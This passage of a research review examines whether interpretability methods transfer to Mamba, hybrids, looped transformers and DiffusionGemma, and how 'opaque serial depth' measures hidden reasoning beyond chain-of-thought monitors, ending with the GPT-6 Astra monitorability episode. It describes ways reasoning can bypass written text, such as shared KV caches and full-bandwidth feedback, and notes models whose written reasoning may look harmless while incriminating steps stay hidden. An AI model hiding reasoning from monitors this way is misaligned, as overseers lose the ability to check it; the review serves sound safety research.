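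The average of these best correlations was 0.681. That number means little without something to compare it with, and Wang and colleagues supplied three comparisons:

| What differs between the two sets of features | Average best correlation |
|---|---|
| Only the random start of the autoencoder | 0.806 |
| The random seed of the Pythia model as well | 0.725 |
| The architecture: Pythia against Mamba | 0.681 |
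| Pythia against a random autoencoder | Almost never above 0.196 |

Retraining the same transformer from a different seed thus lowered the score by 0.08, and changing the architecture lowered it by only another 0.04. With models of 2.8 billion parameters, all the scores were higher, but the seed lowered the score by 0.03 and the architecture by nearly 0.06. RWKV was less similar to Pythia. Pythia's features had an average best match of 0.61 in a small RWKV model, while RWKV's features averaged only 0.49 in Pythia.

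Simple features, such as one that responds to a single word, matched best. More complex ones scored lower even between two Pythia models, because two features can share a theme but respond most strongly to different examples. Wang and colleagues could not identify any feature as belonging to only one architecture, because a low score might mean that Mamba lacks the concept or only that its version has a slightly different emphasis.

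In *Comparing Latent Concept Formation in State Space Models and Transformers*, Nagaraj, Oruganti and colleagues (2026) compared the middle layers of Mamba-130M and Pythia-70M on 10 million tokens of Wikipedia. They classed all but three of Mamba's 12,288 features (99.98 per cent) as aligned with a Pythia feature. They conclude that circuit analysis and steering should probably transfer to models like Mamba "with high fidelity".

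The figure is weaker than it looks. They scored each pair of features by dividing the number of tokens on which both are active by the number on which at least one is. They counted a pair as aligned if it scored above 0.35, a threshold they chose after seeing that all the scores lay between 0.23 and 0.41. If two features are active equally often, even the highest score, 0.41, means they share only about 58 per cent of their tokens.

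There is also no random baseline. For two unrelated features that are each active on a share p of all tokens, the expected score is

p² / (2p − p²) = p / (2 − p)

At p = 0.52 this gives 0.35, and at p = 0.58 it gives 0.41. Features active on slightly more than half the tokens would therefore fall into the "aligned" range by chance. Sparse features should be active far less often than that, but Nagaraj and colleagues give no activity rates. No pair scored above 0.41, which is also odd because Wang and colleagues found that more than a quarter of Pythia's features had a match in Mamba with a correlation above 0.95.

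Pythia's dictionary was also larger than Mamba's, with 32,768 features. This gave each Mamba feature more candidate matches, which Nagaraj and colleagues acknowledge may have inflated the scores. Mamba's smaller dictionary may also have forced single features to represent unrelated patterns. One Mamba feature responded to slashes in web addresses, the hyphen in "K-12" and capital letters in Spanish, while its closest match in Pythia responded only to line breaks after times in tables. Nagaraj and colleagues suspect that Mamba's limited state causes this mixing, but a small dictionary could also cause it. The earlier comparison used dictionaries of equal size and a second transformer as a baseline, so it is much better evidence that the two architectures learn similar features.

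### Circuits and the off-by-one shift

Two models may have matching features but compute differently, so Wang and colleagues examined the induction circuit, which continues a repeated sequence such as A B … A with B. In Mamba-130M, most of this computation happens in the state of layer 17. A short convolution in that layer first mixes each token with the few before it, which combines A with B, and the layer then stores the pair in its state. When A appears again, the layer uses it to retrieve B. A transformer does much the same with two attention heads.

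The difference is that the pair enters Mamba's state one position after B, as the layer processes the next token. Wang and colleagues call this pattern "off-by-one".

*Investigating the Indirect Object Identification circuit in Mamba* (Ensign and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) had already reported the same shift in a model with 370 million parameters and 48 layers. The experiments used prompts like "Marta, Ines and Tom went to the park. Tom and Marta gave a ball to", where the answer is the name that appears only once. Patching suggested that layer 39 was a bottleneck, and the convolution in that layer moved each name forward by one position.

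They then tried to control the answer by averaging, for each name, the activations that entered the layer's state one position after the name. When they subtracted one name's average and added another's, the model preferred the new name more than 95 per cent of the time. Two automatic tools for finding circuits in transformers also worked on this model, and one produced a reduced circuit that answered 88 per cent of new prompts correctly. Their explanation is partial because they did not work out what the layers before and after layer 39 contribute.

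Neither team knows why the shift occurs. Because of it, someone who changed only the state update at the name's own position would miss the name and might wrongly conclude that the layer doesn't use it. The method needs only a small correction, but researchers had to study the new architecture to find it.

Researchers also applied fact editing to Mamba early. Ensign and Garriga-Alonso cite April 2024 work in which Sharma, Atkinson and Bau located facts in Mamba and changed them with ROME, a method developed for GPT models that edits a single weight matrix.

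Some researchers have instead rewritten the recurrent layer so that it looks like attention. Wang and colleagues credit the idea to Ali, Zimerman and Wolf, who published it in March 2024. Take a linear recurrent layer with the update S_t = A_t·S_{t−1} + B_t·x_t and the output y_t = C_t·S_t. If the state starts at zero, the output is a weighted sum of all the inputs so far:

y_t = Σ_s α_ts · x_s, with α_ts = C_t · A_t · … · A_{s+1} · B_s

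α_ts acts as an attention weight. If A is always 0.5 and B and C are 1, the current token has weight 1, the one before it 0.5 and the one before that 0.25. If A drops to zero at a full stop, every token before the full stop gets weight zero. The three researchers later extended the approach to other gated linear recurrent models.

The rewriting gives researchers weights to plot for a model without attention heads, but these weights can be negative and need not add up to one. Each channel of a Mamba layer also has its own set of weights. Interpreting these plots requires at least as much caution as interpreting attention plots in transformers.

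In *Interpreting and Steering State-Space Models via Activation Subspace Bottlenecks*, Mohan, Gupta and colleagues (2026) used such implicit attention weights to look for weak points in Mamba-130M. Several measures pointed to layer 20 of 24. They multiplied 435 of the layer's 768 activation subspaces by five and another 155 by two, without retraining the model. Across seven models, most of which needed their own settings, the method raised scores on six benchmarks by an average of 8.27 per cent.

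The size of that gain is doubtful. Mohan and colleagues report their largest improvement for Mamba, 17.5 per cent, on a test of instruction following. But in a separate check on the same test, the steered model scored 72.5 per cent, the same as the original. Amplifying other layers or randomly chosen subspaces lowered the score, so their choice of what to amplify did matter, if only because it avoided damage. They also report that the unmodified 130-million-parameter model scored 100 per cent on LongBench v2, a hard test of long texts, with inputs cut to 256 tokens, which suggests very lenient scoring. The benchmarks measure ability, so even a reliable gain would not show that steering can make a recurrent model safer.

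### Hybrid models

The hybrids that companies now release are a more relevant test than a small Mamba. Several studies have examined which of their layers retrieve information from earlier in the text. *Some Attention is All You Need for Retrieval* (2025) switched off parts of three hybrids, RecurrentGemma 2B and 9B and Jamba-Mini. Retrieval failed completely without attention, but stayed nearly perfect when about 15 per cent of the attention heads were kept. The paper concludes that the recurrent layers contribute nothing to retrieval.

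*Retrieval-Aware Distillation for Transformer-SSM Hybrids* (2026) found nearly as sharp a division in a hybrid made from Llama-3.2-1B by keeping 20 attention heads and converting the other 492 to recurrent heads. When the researchers removed heads one at a time, 11 of the 20 attention heads and 5 of the 492 recurrent heads proved critical for retrieval.

These ablations showed that retrieval needs attention, but they did not show that attention is enough. *Who Asks, Who Answers* found that some recurrent layers help build attention's query and carry the target of the search in their state. Ablation transferred to hybrids without difficulty, but it led researchers to an explanation that left out the recurrent layers' role.

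*Behavioral Steering in a 35B MoE Language Model via SAE-Decoded Probe Vectors* (Yap, 2026) tested behaviour that matters more directly for safety, using the hybrid model Qwen3.5-35B-A3B. Yap trained nine sparse autoencoders at different depths and used them to build steering vectors for five traits, such as autonomy and deference. The model then worked through 50 simulated tasks in which it could run code, search the web or ask the user for help.

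With the autonomy vector at medium strength, the model asked for help 0.12 times per task instead of 1.04 and made 2.10 other tool calls instead of 0.30. The vectors for tool use and deference also worked to some extent, but those for persistence and risk calibration did not. All of them mainly shifted whether the model acted alone or asked first. The probe for risk calibration was as accurate as the one for tool use, so a probe's accuracy did not predict whether its direction would control behaviour, a problem that also exists in transformers.

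Steering the model while it processed the prompt changed its behaviour, but steering it only during generation had no measurable effect. Yap takes this as evidence that the model's behaviour is determined while it processes the prompt, and that the recurrent layers carry the result forward. The experiment had no ordinary transformer for comparison, so recurrence might not be the cause. Either way, a safeguard that steers this model only during generation could fail.

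Two months later, in *Qwen-Scope*, Alibaba's Qwen Team (2026) released sparse autoencoders for every layer of four Qwen3.5 hybrids, with 2 to 35 billion parameters, and of three Qwen3 transformers. The same training procedure worked for both. To keep training stable, the team had to filter out extremely large activations, which were most common in two of the transformers. This is good evidence that sparse autoencoders can be trained on hybrids at a useful size, but weaker evidence that they work equally well there, because the team's two steering examples, removing stray Chinese text from an English answer and switching to a classical Chinese style, both use Qwen3.

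### Looped transformers

Results on looped transformers are more mixed. In *Latent Chain-of-Thought?*, Lu, Yang and colleagues (2025) looked for intermediate reasoning steps inside Huginn, the 3.5-billion-parameter looped model. They decoded its internal vectors into words and tracked how highly the intermediate and final results ranked with each loop. They found only limited evidence of readable step-by-step reasoning, and how readable a vector was depended heavily on its layer in the loop and the decoding method.

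It isn't clear whether the lenses missed any reasoning. Lu and colleagues also found that extra loops improved Huginn's answers only slightly, so the model may not have been doing much step-by-step reasoning.

*A Mechanistic Analysis of Looped Reasoning Language Models* (2026) reports more encouraging results. After enough loops, each layer's output often settles near its own fixed point, so the model repeats a regular cycle. Within each loop, the layers tend to go through the same broad stages as an ordinary transformer. If so, what researchers know about early and late layers should apply to every pass. But Sesodia and colleagues found that the contents can change from pass to pass, so a tool for looped models needs to handle both the repeated stages and the changing contents.

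This research is growing quickly. *The Ignition Is Real, and It Lives at the Readout* (2026) studies a looped model and cites several papers from April to July 2026 on how such models reason and how to read their internal states.

### DiffusionGemma

Google DeepMind's DiffusionGemma differs more from ordinary models in how it generates text. It starts with a block of 256 random tokens, called a canvas, and revises the whole block in up to 48 steps, though usually only 12 to 16. A later word can therefore influence an earlier one. The model passes its current tokens from each step to the next, along with a vector for each position that people cannot read directly.

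Engels, McDougall and colleagues (2026), in *How Transparent is DiffusionGemma?*, tested whether they could turn those vectors into words. Each vector is a blend of the word vectors for the tokens the model considers likely at that position. When they kept only the information about tokens with a probability above 3 per cent, the model did as well as before on coding, mathematics and science tests. At every step, more than 85 per cent of the tokens they kept were guesses at the final word in that position or a nearby one, or similar words. A person could therefore read most of what passes between steps, so we should expect the design to allow less hidden reasoning.

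Engels and colleagues then compared how much a monitor could learn from the written reasoning and answers of DiffusionGemma and Gemma 4, the ordinary model from which DiffusionGemma takes its architecture. In one kind of test, they added something to the prompt that changed the model's behaviour and checked whether the monitor could detect the addition's influence. DiffusionGemma scored about as well as Gemma 4.

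That comparison has gaps. The answers filled several canvases, which DiffusionGemma writes in order, as an ordinary model writes words, so monitoring might work less well on reasoning that fits within one canvas. Several planned tests produced no usable comparison. Only one was designed to catch misbehaviour, such as cheating on an impossible coding task, and DiffusionGemma never misbehaved in it.

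In case studies, Engels and colleagues found reasoning that the final text does not show. They asked the model to continue a number sequence but to write "Gold" in place of any final digit 3. In some runs, it first wrote the 3, used it to work out the later numbers, and only then replaced it. They also asked the model to say how many square numbers lie between 400 and 800 before giving its reasoning. It first wrote 9, filled in the reasoning below, and then changed the answer to 8. A monitor that saw only the finished text might infer that the model wrote 8 before the reasoning.

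Engels and colleagues also had trouble applying the logit lens to the layers within a step, and they do not know why. DiffusionGemma has largely the same transformer layers as Gemma 4, so a new way of generating text may be enough to make a simple tool less reliable. They suggest trying the tuned lens instead, and they list natural language autoencoders and activation patching across steps as future work.

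### How long the tools took to arrive

Mamba appeared in December 2023. The first paper to rewrite it as attention followed in March 2024, and Paulo and colleagues released the first version of their study in April. The table gives the corresponding intervals for other designs. Earlier work may exist, so the intervals are upper limits.

| Design | Appeared | Method and date | Interval |
|---|---|---|---|
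| RWKV | May 2023 | Steering, lenses and probes, April 2024 | 11 months |
| Mamba | December 2023 | Implicit attention, March 2024 | 3 months |
| Mamba | December 2023 | Steering, lenses and probes, April 2024 | 4 months |
| Mamba | December 2023 | Circuit analysis, July 2024 | 7 months |
| Mamba | December 2023 | Comparison of sparse features, October 2024 | 10 months |
| RecurrentGemma (hybrid) | April 2024 | Ablation of attention and recurrence, October 2025 | 18 months |
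| Huginn (looped) | February 2025 | Decoding of internal states, July 2025 | 5 months |
| Qwen3.5 (hybrid) | February 2026 | Sparse autoencoders and steering, March 2026 | 1 month |
| DiffusionGemma | June 2026 | Bottleneck and monitoring tests, June 2026 | Under a month |

The shortest delays are also the most recent. Qwen3.5 uses a kind of recurrent layer that researchers already knew, and DiffusionGemma was studied by its own developer. Having developers study their own models is probably the best way to shorten the delay, since they can start before release. Outsiders have to wait for the release, and they cannot inspect the internals of closed models at all.

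Working tools can also lag behind the first paper on an architecture. Nearly three years after Mamba appeared, Nagaraj and colleagues had to train their own sparse autoencoder for Mamba-130M because they found no robust public one for its middle layers. They could download one for Pythia. Frontier models may stay current for only a few months. Moonshot, for example, released Kimi K3 in July 2026 and K3.1 Pro in November. If tools for a substantially new design took as long as circuit analysis did for Mamba, the first frontier model built on that design could be out of date before anyone could examine it properly.

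### Near relatives and distant designs

Steering, probes, lenses, sparse autoencoders and circuit analysis have each worked on at least one model without ordinary attention. These results rule out the strongest version of the stranding claim, that leaving the standard transformer makes existing interpretability methods useless. For architectures similar to the transformer, moving the methods has mostly involved some delay, some retraining and a few corrections, such as the off-by-one shift.

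These experiments are much weaker evidence about designs further from the transformer, because the methods may have worked only where the models still resembled it. Paulo and colleagues point out that the tuned lens depends on a residual stream, which Mamba and RWKV also have. Hybrids, looped transformers and DiffusionGemma have one too, and all of these models still turn vectors into words from a fixed vocabulary. None of the experiments tested a cellular model or a nonlinear recurrent language model. In November 2026, Barez and colleagues still listed transferring methods beyond transformers among the field's open problems.

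Model size is another limit. The circuit studies of Mamba used models with 130 and 370 million parameters, and the feature comparison went up to 2.8 billion. Kimi K3 has 80 times as many parameters as the hybrid that Yap steered. Few of the tests involved the behaviour that a safety team would most want to detect. Steering barely affected sycophancy and refusal in the smaller models, and no experiment on a recurrent model repeated the kind of audit in which natural language autoencoders helped uncover a hidden motive.

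The next test could be inexpensive, because Dragon Hatchling, which began as a design with local connections, already exists at sizes from 10 million to 1 billion parameters. Researchers could compare its features with those of a transformer of the same size, using a second transformer trained from a different seed as the baseline, as Wang and colleagues did. If the gap were much larger than the 0.04 found for Mamba, that would be the first measured sign that findings from transformers become less useful as designs differ more from transformers.

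## How much hidden reasoning each architecture allows

Chain-of-thought monitoring depends on a limit of the transformer architecture. A result from the top layer can get back to the bottom only as a written token, so long sequential reasoning has to pass through the text. The KV cache doesn't remove this limit, because only layers above the one that produced a stored result can read it. Korbak and colleagues add that people can usually understand this text, because models learn from human writing to use words much as people do.

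Other architectures may not have this limit. The *Issue Brief on Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2026), from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, recommends preferring architectures that need written reasoning for serial work, all else being equal, until interpretability methods offer similar insight. To follow that advice, developers need a way to measure how much hidden reasoning an architecture allows.

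### Counting the steps between readable points

Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah (2026), in *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth*, propose such a measure, based on circuit depth from complexity theory. They treat the model's calculation as a network of small operations called gates, each of which either combines two numbers, for instance by adding them, or applies a function to a single number. The depth is the number of gates on the longest path from input to output, so operations that can run in parallel add nothing to it. Counting layers would not work well, because it is unclear what counts as a layer in a new design, and some layers do more in sequence than others.

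Researchers then mark the points that people can read, which for an ordinary language model are its tokens. Opaque serial depth is the length of the longest path between two readable points that doesn't pass through another one. Many circuits can compute the same function, and the definition uses the shallowest one of reasonable size. Without the size limit, a huge lookup table would make every model look shallow. There is no practical way to find the shallowest circuit, so researchers find any circuit that computes the function and report its depth as an upper bound.

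Brown-Cohen and colleagues' example is a small network with one input, two hidden layers of four neurons each, and one output:

- In the first layer, each neuron multiplies the input by a weight and then sets a negative result to zero, which takes 2 steps.
- In the second layer, each neuron multiplies its four inputs by weights (1 step), adds the products in pairs and then adds the two sums (2 steps), and sets a negative result to zero (1 step), for a total of 4.
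- The output neuron multiplies and adds in the same way, which takes 3 steps.

The depth is therefore at most 2 + 4 + 3 = 9. Adding *n* numbers in pairs takes about log₂ *n* steps, so extra width adds little depth. With 4,096 neurons per layer instead of four, each sum would take 12 steps instead of 2, and the total depth would rise only to 29.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues calculated bounds by hand for Google's Gemma 3 models, ranging from 4,490 steps for the 1-billion-parameter model to 11,662 for the 27-billion-parameter model. Both figures are for the longest texts the models accept, but length matters little. The largest model's bound is 11,322 + 20·log₂ T for a text of T tokens, so doubling the text adds 20 steps.

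They also released software that calculates a bound from a model's code in seconds, though its bounds for Gemma 3 are about 28 per cent higher than those worked out by hand. It gave 4,096 steps for a mixture-of-experts model with 11 billion active parameters and 11,268 for Gemma 3 12B, which has no experts. They conclude that experts probably lower depth. They ran the first model on 512 tokens and Gemma at its maximum length, but by Gemma's formula that difference accounts for only about 128 steps of the gap. The number of layers matters much more, and the mixture-of-experts model had 28 while Gemma had 48.

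However, mixture-of-experts models do not always have a low bound. Engels and colleagues ran the same software on the next generation of Gemma and got a bound of 21,235 for a mixture-of-experts model with 26 billion parameters, compared with 13,750 for a model with 31 billion parameters and no experts.

### How hidden depth grows

A growth rate shows what happens when developers scale a design up, whereas a single figure applies only to one model. In the table, L is the number of layers, D the width of the vectors, T the number of tokens, and T_cot the number of hidden reasoning steps.

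| Architecture | Growth of opaque serial depth |
|---|---|
| Transformer | L × (log T + log D) |
| Nonlinear recurrent network | (L + T) × log D |
| Latent chain of thought | L × T_cot × (log T + log D) |
| Unreadable persistent memory | No bound |

In a transformer, a hidden path can only move up through the L layers. Each layer sums as many as D numbers, and attention also sums contributions from as many as T tokens, which explains the two logarithms. In a nonlinear recurrent network, the path can also move sideways through the state, from one token to the next, so it can take at most L steps up and T steps sideways, for a total of L + T.

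A latent chain of thought multiplies the number of hidden reasoning steps a model can take. The model feeds its final vector back in as the next input instead of writing a word, so hidden reasoning can pass through all the layers again at every step. Meta's COCONUT is the standard example. A model with unreadable persistent memory stores internal vectors and uses them in later conversations. Each stored vector can build on earlier ones, so the hidden chain has no fixed end. Notes saved as text do not extend the hidden chain.

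### A rule for what counts as readable

All these results depend on which points count as readable, which Brown-Cohen and colleagues leave partly to judgement. One test they suggest is whether people or monitoring software can answer questions about the model's reasoning from what they read at that point. The other is whether training made the model imitate human writing there.

*An Operationalization of Opaque Serial Depth* (Sheffield, Westover and colleagues, 2026) turns the second test into a set of rules. The paper comes from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, and its measure is called NLS depth. A point counts as readable if it meets three conditions. Pretraining must have taught the model to produce human-understandable material there, such as text, code or images. Every token the model can output there must get its meaning from that training. Developers must not have altered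 the model to treat those tokens as some other kind of data. These rules exclude internal vectors, invented vocabularies and blends of several words.

Developers can therefore work out NLS depth from the design and the training plan before training starts, which makes it easy to use in planning. Ordinary reinforcement learning doesn't change NLS depth, even if it garbles the chain of thought, so a low NLS depth doesn't show that a finished model's reasoning is legible.

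Sheffield and colleagues also use more powerful gates, each of which can compute any function of two 32-bit values, and limit a circuit to 10²⁶ of them. For an ordinary transformer with L layers, width d and a text of S tokens, they give

NLS depth ≈ L × (4⌈log₂ d⌉ + ⌈log₂ S⌉ + 17)

where the brackets mean rounding up. A model with 100 layers, a width of 16,384 and a text of 2²⁰ tokens (about a million) comes to 100 × (56 + 20 + 17) = 9,300. Doubling the width adds 400 and doubling the text adds 100. Running the whole stack of layers twice gives 18,600, the same as for a transformer with 200 different layers.

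A nonlinear recurrent network of the same size, processing 100,000 tokens, reaches (100 + 100,000) × 14, or about 1.4 million. This figure is rough because it leaves out constant factors, but it is already 150 times the transformer's.

Measured depth varies greatly with the counting method. For the smallest Gemma 3 model, the software gives 5,728, the original hand calculation gives 4,490, and the method used by Sheffield and colleagues gives 1,954. They therefore recommend that companies with secret architectures report depth as a multiple of a public model's depth, calculated the same way.

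Researchers have found no open model with a written chain of thought whose NLS depth exceeds 17,000. Among open models, depth has grown roughly with the fourth root of the number of active parameters. If that relationship holds and training compute keeps growing fivefold a year, depth will rise by about 22 per cent a year and double every three to four years. A developer can double it immediately by adding a second loop.

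### Why parallel training keeps hidden depth low

Mamba and Kimi K3 both carry a state from token to token, but they are shallower than a nonlinear recurrent network because their recurrent updates are linear. A parallel scan can compute 100,000 linear steps in about 17 rounds. The scan is a circuit, and the definition of depth uses the shallowest circuit that computes the function, so a linear recurrent model counts as fairly shallow even when a chip runs it one token at a time.

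Sheffield and colleagues put Mamba's depth moderately above that of a comparable transformer. The DeltaNet layers in models like K3 add somewhat more depth, and they consider K3 "somewhat concerning" for monitoring. But K3 is an open model, so its depth is no more than 17,000.

The same reasoning applies to other designs. If developers can train a model on a whole text in a few sequential steps, those steps form a shallow circuit for the model's calculation. A model that trains quickly in parallel must therefore have low hidden depth, provided it does the same calculation in use as in training.

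Complexity theory supports this link. Merrill and colleagues show that circuits for linear recurrent networks need depth only slightly greater than log *n* for a text of *n* tokens, while circuits for nonlinear ones probably need at least log² *n*. For texts of 64,000 to a million tokens, log *n* is 16 to 20 and log² *n* is 256 to 400.

Even a depth of 400 is far below the 100,000 sequential steps in the earlier example, but the general method for reaching such a low depth must track every possible state of the network. A state of only 100 bits has about 10³⁰ possible values, more than the 10²⁶ gates that NLS depth allows. The step-by-step count is therefore the more useful bound for a realistic network. An exception is nonlinear networks that are predictable enough for repeated approximation to work quickly. These would be easier to train in parallel, and their hidden depth would be lower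 for the same reason.

Merrill and colleagues also tested whether the extra depth makes a practical difference. They gave small models a list of links between numbered points, with at most one link leading out of each point, and asked whether a path led from a start to a target. If the links are 1→3, 2→5, 3→4 and 4→7, a model starting at 1 can read from left to right and remember only its current point, which becomes 3, then 4, then 7. All the models did well on graphs of up to 100 points, the sizes they had trained on. On graphs of 101 to 300 points, the nonlinear network stayed nearly perfect, while the transformer, Mamba, DeltaNet and RWKV-7 got much worse.

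On a second task, multiplying a long series of small matrices, DeltaNet and RWKV-7 did well but Mamba and the transformer did not. This fits K3's position above an ordinary transformer. The models were small and trained on one task at a time, but the results suggest that greater depth lets a model do longer calculations without writing out intermediate steps.

GPUs are best suited to architectures that can process a whole text in parallel, which happens to protect chain-of-thought monitoring. A chip that made step-by-step recurrence efficient, perhaps by keeping the weights and the state beside the arithmetic units, would remove the disadvantage that has kept nonlinear recurrent networks out of frontier models. Wiring costs could therefore help or harm monitoring, depending on the hardware engineers build in response.

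Cellular models, which wiring costs favour most, would also be fairly deep because their updates are nonlinear and have to run in order. If each cell holds 4,096 numbers and reads its eight neighbours, a thousand updates come to about 15,000 steps by growth rate alone, compared with 3,400 for the 100-layer transformer counted the same way. If the grid also kept its state from one word to the next, the depth would increase with every word.

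### Full-bandwidth transformers

*Full-bandwidth Transformer* (Wang, Cai and colleagues, 2026) describes a model that trains in parallel but does a different calculation in use. A transformer normally discards its final vector after choosing a token. This model combines that vector with the chosen token and uses the result as its next input. It still writes ordinary text, but it also passes a hidden vector from the top layer back to the bottom at every token.

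Training this token by token would be very slow. Instead, training runs the model on the whole text as usual, shifts all the final vectors one position to the right, and runs the model again with those vectors as extra input. Each pass handles all the tokens in parallel. In one schedule, 75 per cent of the training text got one pass, 22 per cent got two and 3 per cent got three. The three-pass share was enough to keep the model stable while it generated hundreds of tokens.

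In use, however, a hidden path can pass through every layer at every token. At the example transformer's 9,300 steps per token, 100,000 tokens would give an NLS depth of 930 million. Wang and colleagues correctly point out that their design does not increase the total number of sequential steps needed to write a text of a given length, but monitoring depends on how many of those steps can bypass the text.

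A model with this design, with 1 billion parameters and 200 billion training tokens, scored 67.9 per cent on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, after instruction tuning. A standard transformer scored 62.9 per cent with the same number of tokens and 68.4 per cent with twice as many. The extra passes raised training compute to the equivalent of only 256 billion tokens. Before instruction tuning and without worked examples in the prompt, the model also tended to write shorter reasoning, as one would expect if some of the reasoning had moved into the hidden vectors.

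Wiring costs count against nonlinear recurrence but would do little to discourage a full-bandwidth transformer. This design leaves the KV cache unchanged and adds only two matrix multiplications per token, less than 1 per cent of the work.

The tested model does not seem to use much of its available depth. Wang and colleagues took four answers to maths problems, averaging 420 tokens, and tried to recreate the model's KV cache from the text with a few parallel passes. The original calculation could have been 420 passes deep, but three passes recovered the keys and values to within about 1.2 per cent and gave the same most likely next word at 99.88 per cent of positions.

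This is reassuring about one small model, but its training used at most three passes. Reinforcement learning on long answers might teach a model to use longer hidden chains, and Wang and colleagues leave this to future work. A follow-up, *Attention Latent Feedback* (2026), widens the channel further by letting layers use the outputs of several later layers at the previous token.

### DiffusionGemma and the position of each design

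DiffusionGemma revises a block of text in repeated steps, and its opaque serial depth depends heavily on whether the vectors it passes between steps count as readable. If they are unreadable, Engels and colleagues put the depth at up to 608,016, or 28.6 times that of the ordinary Gemma 4 model with the same layers. That assumes the maximum of 48 steps, and typical use would give about a third as much. If the vectors are readable, the figure is 23,571, or 1.1 times that of the Gemma 4 model.

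Engels and colleagues found that a few likely words can replace each vector without making the model worse, which supports the lower figure. Under Sheffield and colleagues' rules, the higher figure applies because the vectors did not start out as human-readable material. Sheffield and colleagues also expect translations of vectors into words to become less reliable as models grow. Testing a finished model directly seems to give better evidence than a rule about how it began, but developers can apply the rule before they spend money on training.

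| Architecture | Hidden depth compared with a similar transformer |
|---|---|
| Transformer | 1 |
| Transformer looped twice | 2 |
| Mamba | Moderately above 1 |
| Kimi K3 | Moderately above 1 |
| DiffusionGemma | 1.1 or up to 28.6, depending on whether its vectors count as readable |
| Nonlinear recurrent network, 100,000 tokens | 150 or more |
| Full-bandwidth transformer, 100,000 tokens | 100,000 |

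### How much a low figure guarantees

Geoffrey Irving of the UK AI Security Institute doubts that bounds of this size guarantee much. Irving asked experts in circuit complexity about the argument. *How concerned should we be about Astra’s recurrent architecture?* quotes the answer that "you have to bound it *very low*" for a limit on depth to be of significant use. Irving calls a depth in the hundreds, which the article takes to mean layers, a "fake bound".

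Theory supports Irving's view. Known circuits can multiply two *n*-digit numbers in a depth proportional to log *n*. For an input of a million numbers, log₂ *n* is about 20, and the example transformer's 9,300 steps are about 465 times that. Complexity theorists also haven't proved that even one problem ordinary computers can solve efficiently needs more than logarithmic depth. So nobody can prove that a particular dangerous plan needs too many steps for a model to work out between one word and the next.

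Trained networks are much less efficient than the best possible circuits, and written reasoning helps them with hard problems. The bound is therefore more useful for comparing architectures than for certifying one as safe. OpenAI, for instance, compared GPT-6 Astra's depth with GPT-4's when reports of looping raised concerns.

Proposed thresholds are also hard to apply. Fabien Roger, a researcher at Anthropic, suggested treating a model as reasoning mainly in text if no hidden path exceeds 100,000 serial operations. Roger counts about 400 serial operations per token for GPT-3, which would leave room for 250 loops. The NLS formula gives about 8,100 for the same model, so a threshold means little unless it specifies how to count operations.

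A looped transformer can also lose its bound on depth when its passes share a KV cache to save memory. Normally each pass keeps its own cache, so the first pass on a new token reads only what first passes stored for earlier tokens. The paper that introduced the looped model Huginn also describes a smaller, shared cache. With eight passes and room for four, the fifth pass overwrites what the first one stored, and the first pass on the next token reads what the fifth stored. Information can therefore move from a late pass to an early one at every token without appearing in the text. Sheffield and colleagues say that depth then grows in proportion to the number of tokens.

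Developers have a reason to make this change because looping multiplies a cache that already takes up a lot of memory for long texts. The bound still holds if later passes read what earlier passes stored, but not if earlier passes read what later passes stored. A developer who reports only the number of loops therefore leaves out essential information about which passes read from which.

Another objection is that depth is not the same as ability. DeepSeek-V4-Pro has an unusually high NLS depth, largely because each of its 61 layers runs two normalisation procedures of about 100 steps, which adds 12,200 in total. Each procedure works on just 16 numbers and has no learned parameters, so it can't do dangerous reasoning. Sheffield and colleagues call this a flaw in their definition.

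Depth can also understate a change in ability. Gould and colleagues (2026) measured the length of tasks, in human working time, that models can complete without written reasoning. According to *How concerned should we be about Astra's recurrent architecture?*, they found that 1.3 times as many layers went with a doubling of that length. If this held generally, doubling the layers would mean tasks about six times as long. The relationship is uncertain, because models with more layers usually differ in other ways, and repeating the same layers probably helps less than adding new ones. It is still a good reason to measure what models can do without written reasoning, as well as their depth. In *Proposal for tracking the effects of architecture on monitorability* (2026), Redwood Research asks AI companies to share evidence on how monitoring varies with both architecture and training.

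Even in a low-depth architecture, the written reasoning can be misleading. Korbak and colleagues warn that even on a hard task, the written part may look harmless while the incriminating part stays inside the model. They also leave open whether the most serious harms require long reasoning. An ordinary transformer could plan an action that needs little planning within a single pass, and the chain of thought would then show no sign of it.

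## GPT-6 Astra: a reported change of architecture and its effect on monitoring

On 1 September 2026, The Information's exclusive *OpenAI Technique in ‘Astra’ Model Sparks Security Concerns* reported that GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI was about to release, used recurrent depth, another name for looping. The source was a person with knowledge of Astra's development. *Astra Is Hard to Monitor* (2026), a long review of the episode, quotes the article's main passages. The Information reported that the technique had improved the model's performance but meant that Astra and models like it would reveal less of their thinking. It added that this wasn't necessarily a significant problem in Astra itself, and that people inside OpenAI and elsewhere worried more about developers who might take the technique further.

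On the same day, OpenAI promised in a blog post to deploy Astra with additional chain-of-thought monitoring, as Gizmodo's *OpenAI Says Humans Need to Be Able to Monitor How AI Thinks* pointed out. About four hours after the story broke, Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, replied on social media that the depth of the computation in the company's frontier models, including Astra, was "within a factor of two of GPT-4". Pachocki added that chain-of-thought monitoring was fragile and getting worse, but for reasons that did not depend on architecture. OpenAI released Astra on 3 September, and Pachocki published an essay on the subject three days later.

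OpenAI has not confirmed the design. Kahn (2026), in *Safety experts warn novel design of OpenAI’s Astra model*, came closest to a confirmation by paraphrasing OpenAI researchers as saying that the company had limited its use of looping. But Tomek Korbak, who defended the company, wrote that no frontier laboratory had yet trained a frontier-scale recurrent language model. His statement is consistent with Kahn's report only if a few loops don't count as recurrence. Raschka thinks Astra is highly likely to use looping, but notes that Pachocki's statement would also fit a model with twice as many ordinary layers.

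OpenAI has never published GPT-4's depth, and Pachocki did not explain how the company counts it or whether his figure covers one token or a whole answer. The last distinction matters because a looped model whose passes share a KV cache can carry hidden reasoning from token to token. His statement also doesn't compare Astra with GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI's previous leading model. If both are within a factor of two of GPT-4's depth, Astra could be up to four times as deep as Sol. *How concerned should we be about Astra’s recurrent architecture?* guesses that Astra runs three or four loops.

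### What the tests found

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports "a substantial decrease" in chain-of-thought monitorability compared with earlier models. OpenAI measured this by having a second model examine Astra's work and answer a question about it, such as whether a hint in the prompt had influenced Astra's answer. This monitor did worse on Astra than on Sol at most lengths of reasoning when it was given only the written reasoning, and also when it was given the reasoning, actions and final answers together, as OpenAI's monitors are in actual use. It did better on Astra when it was given only the actions and final answers.

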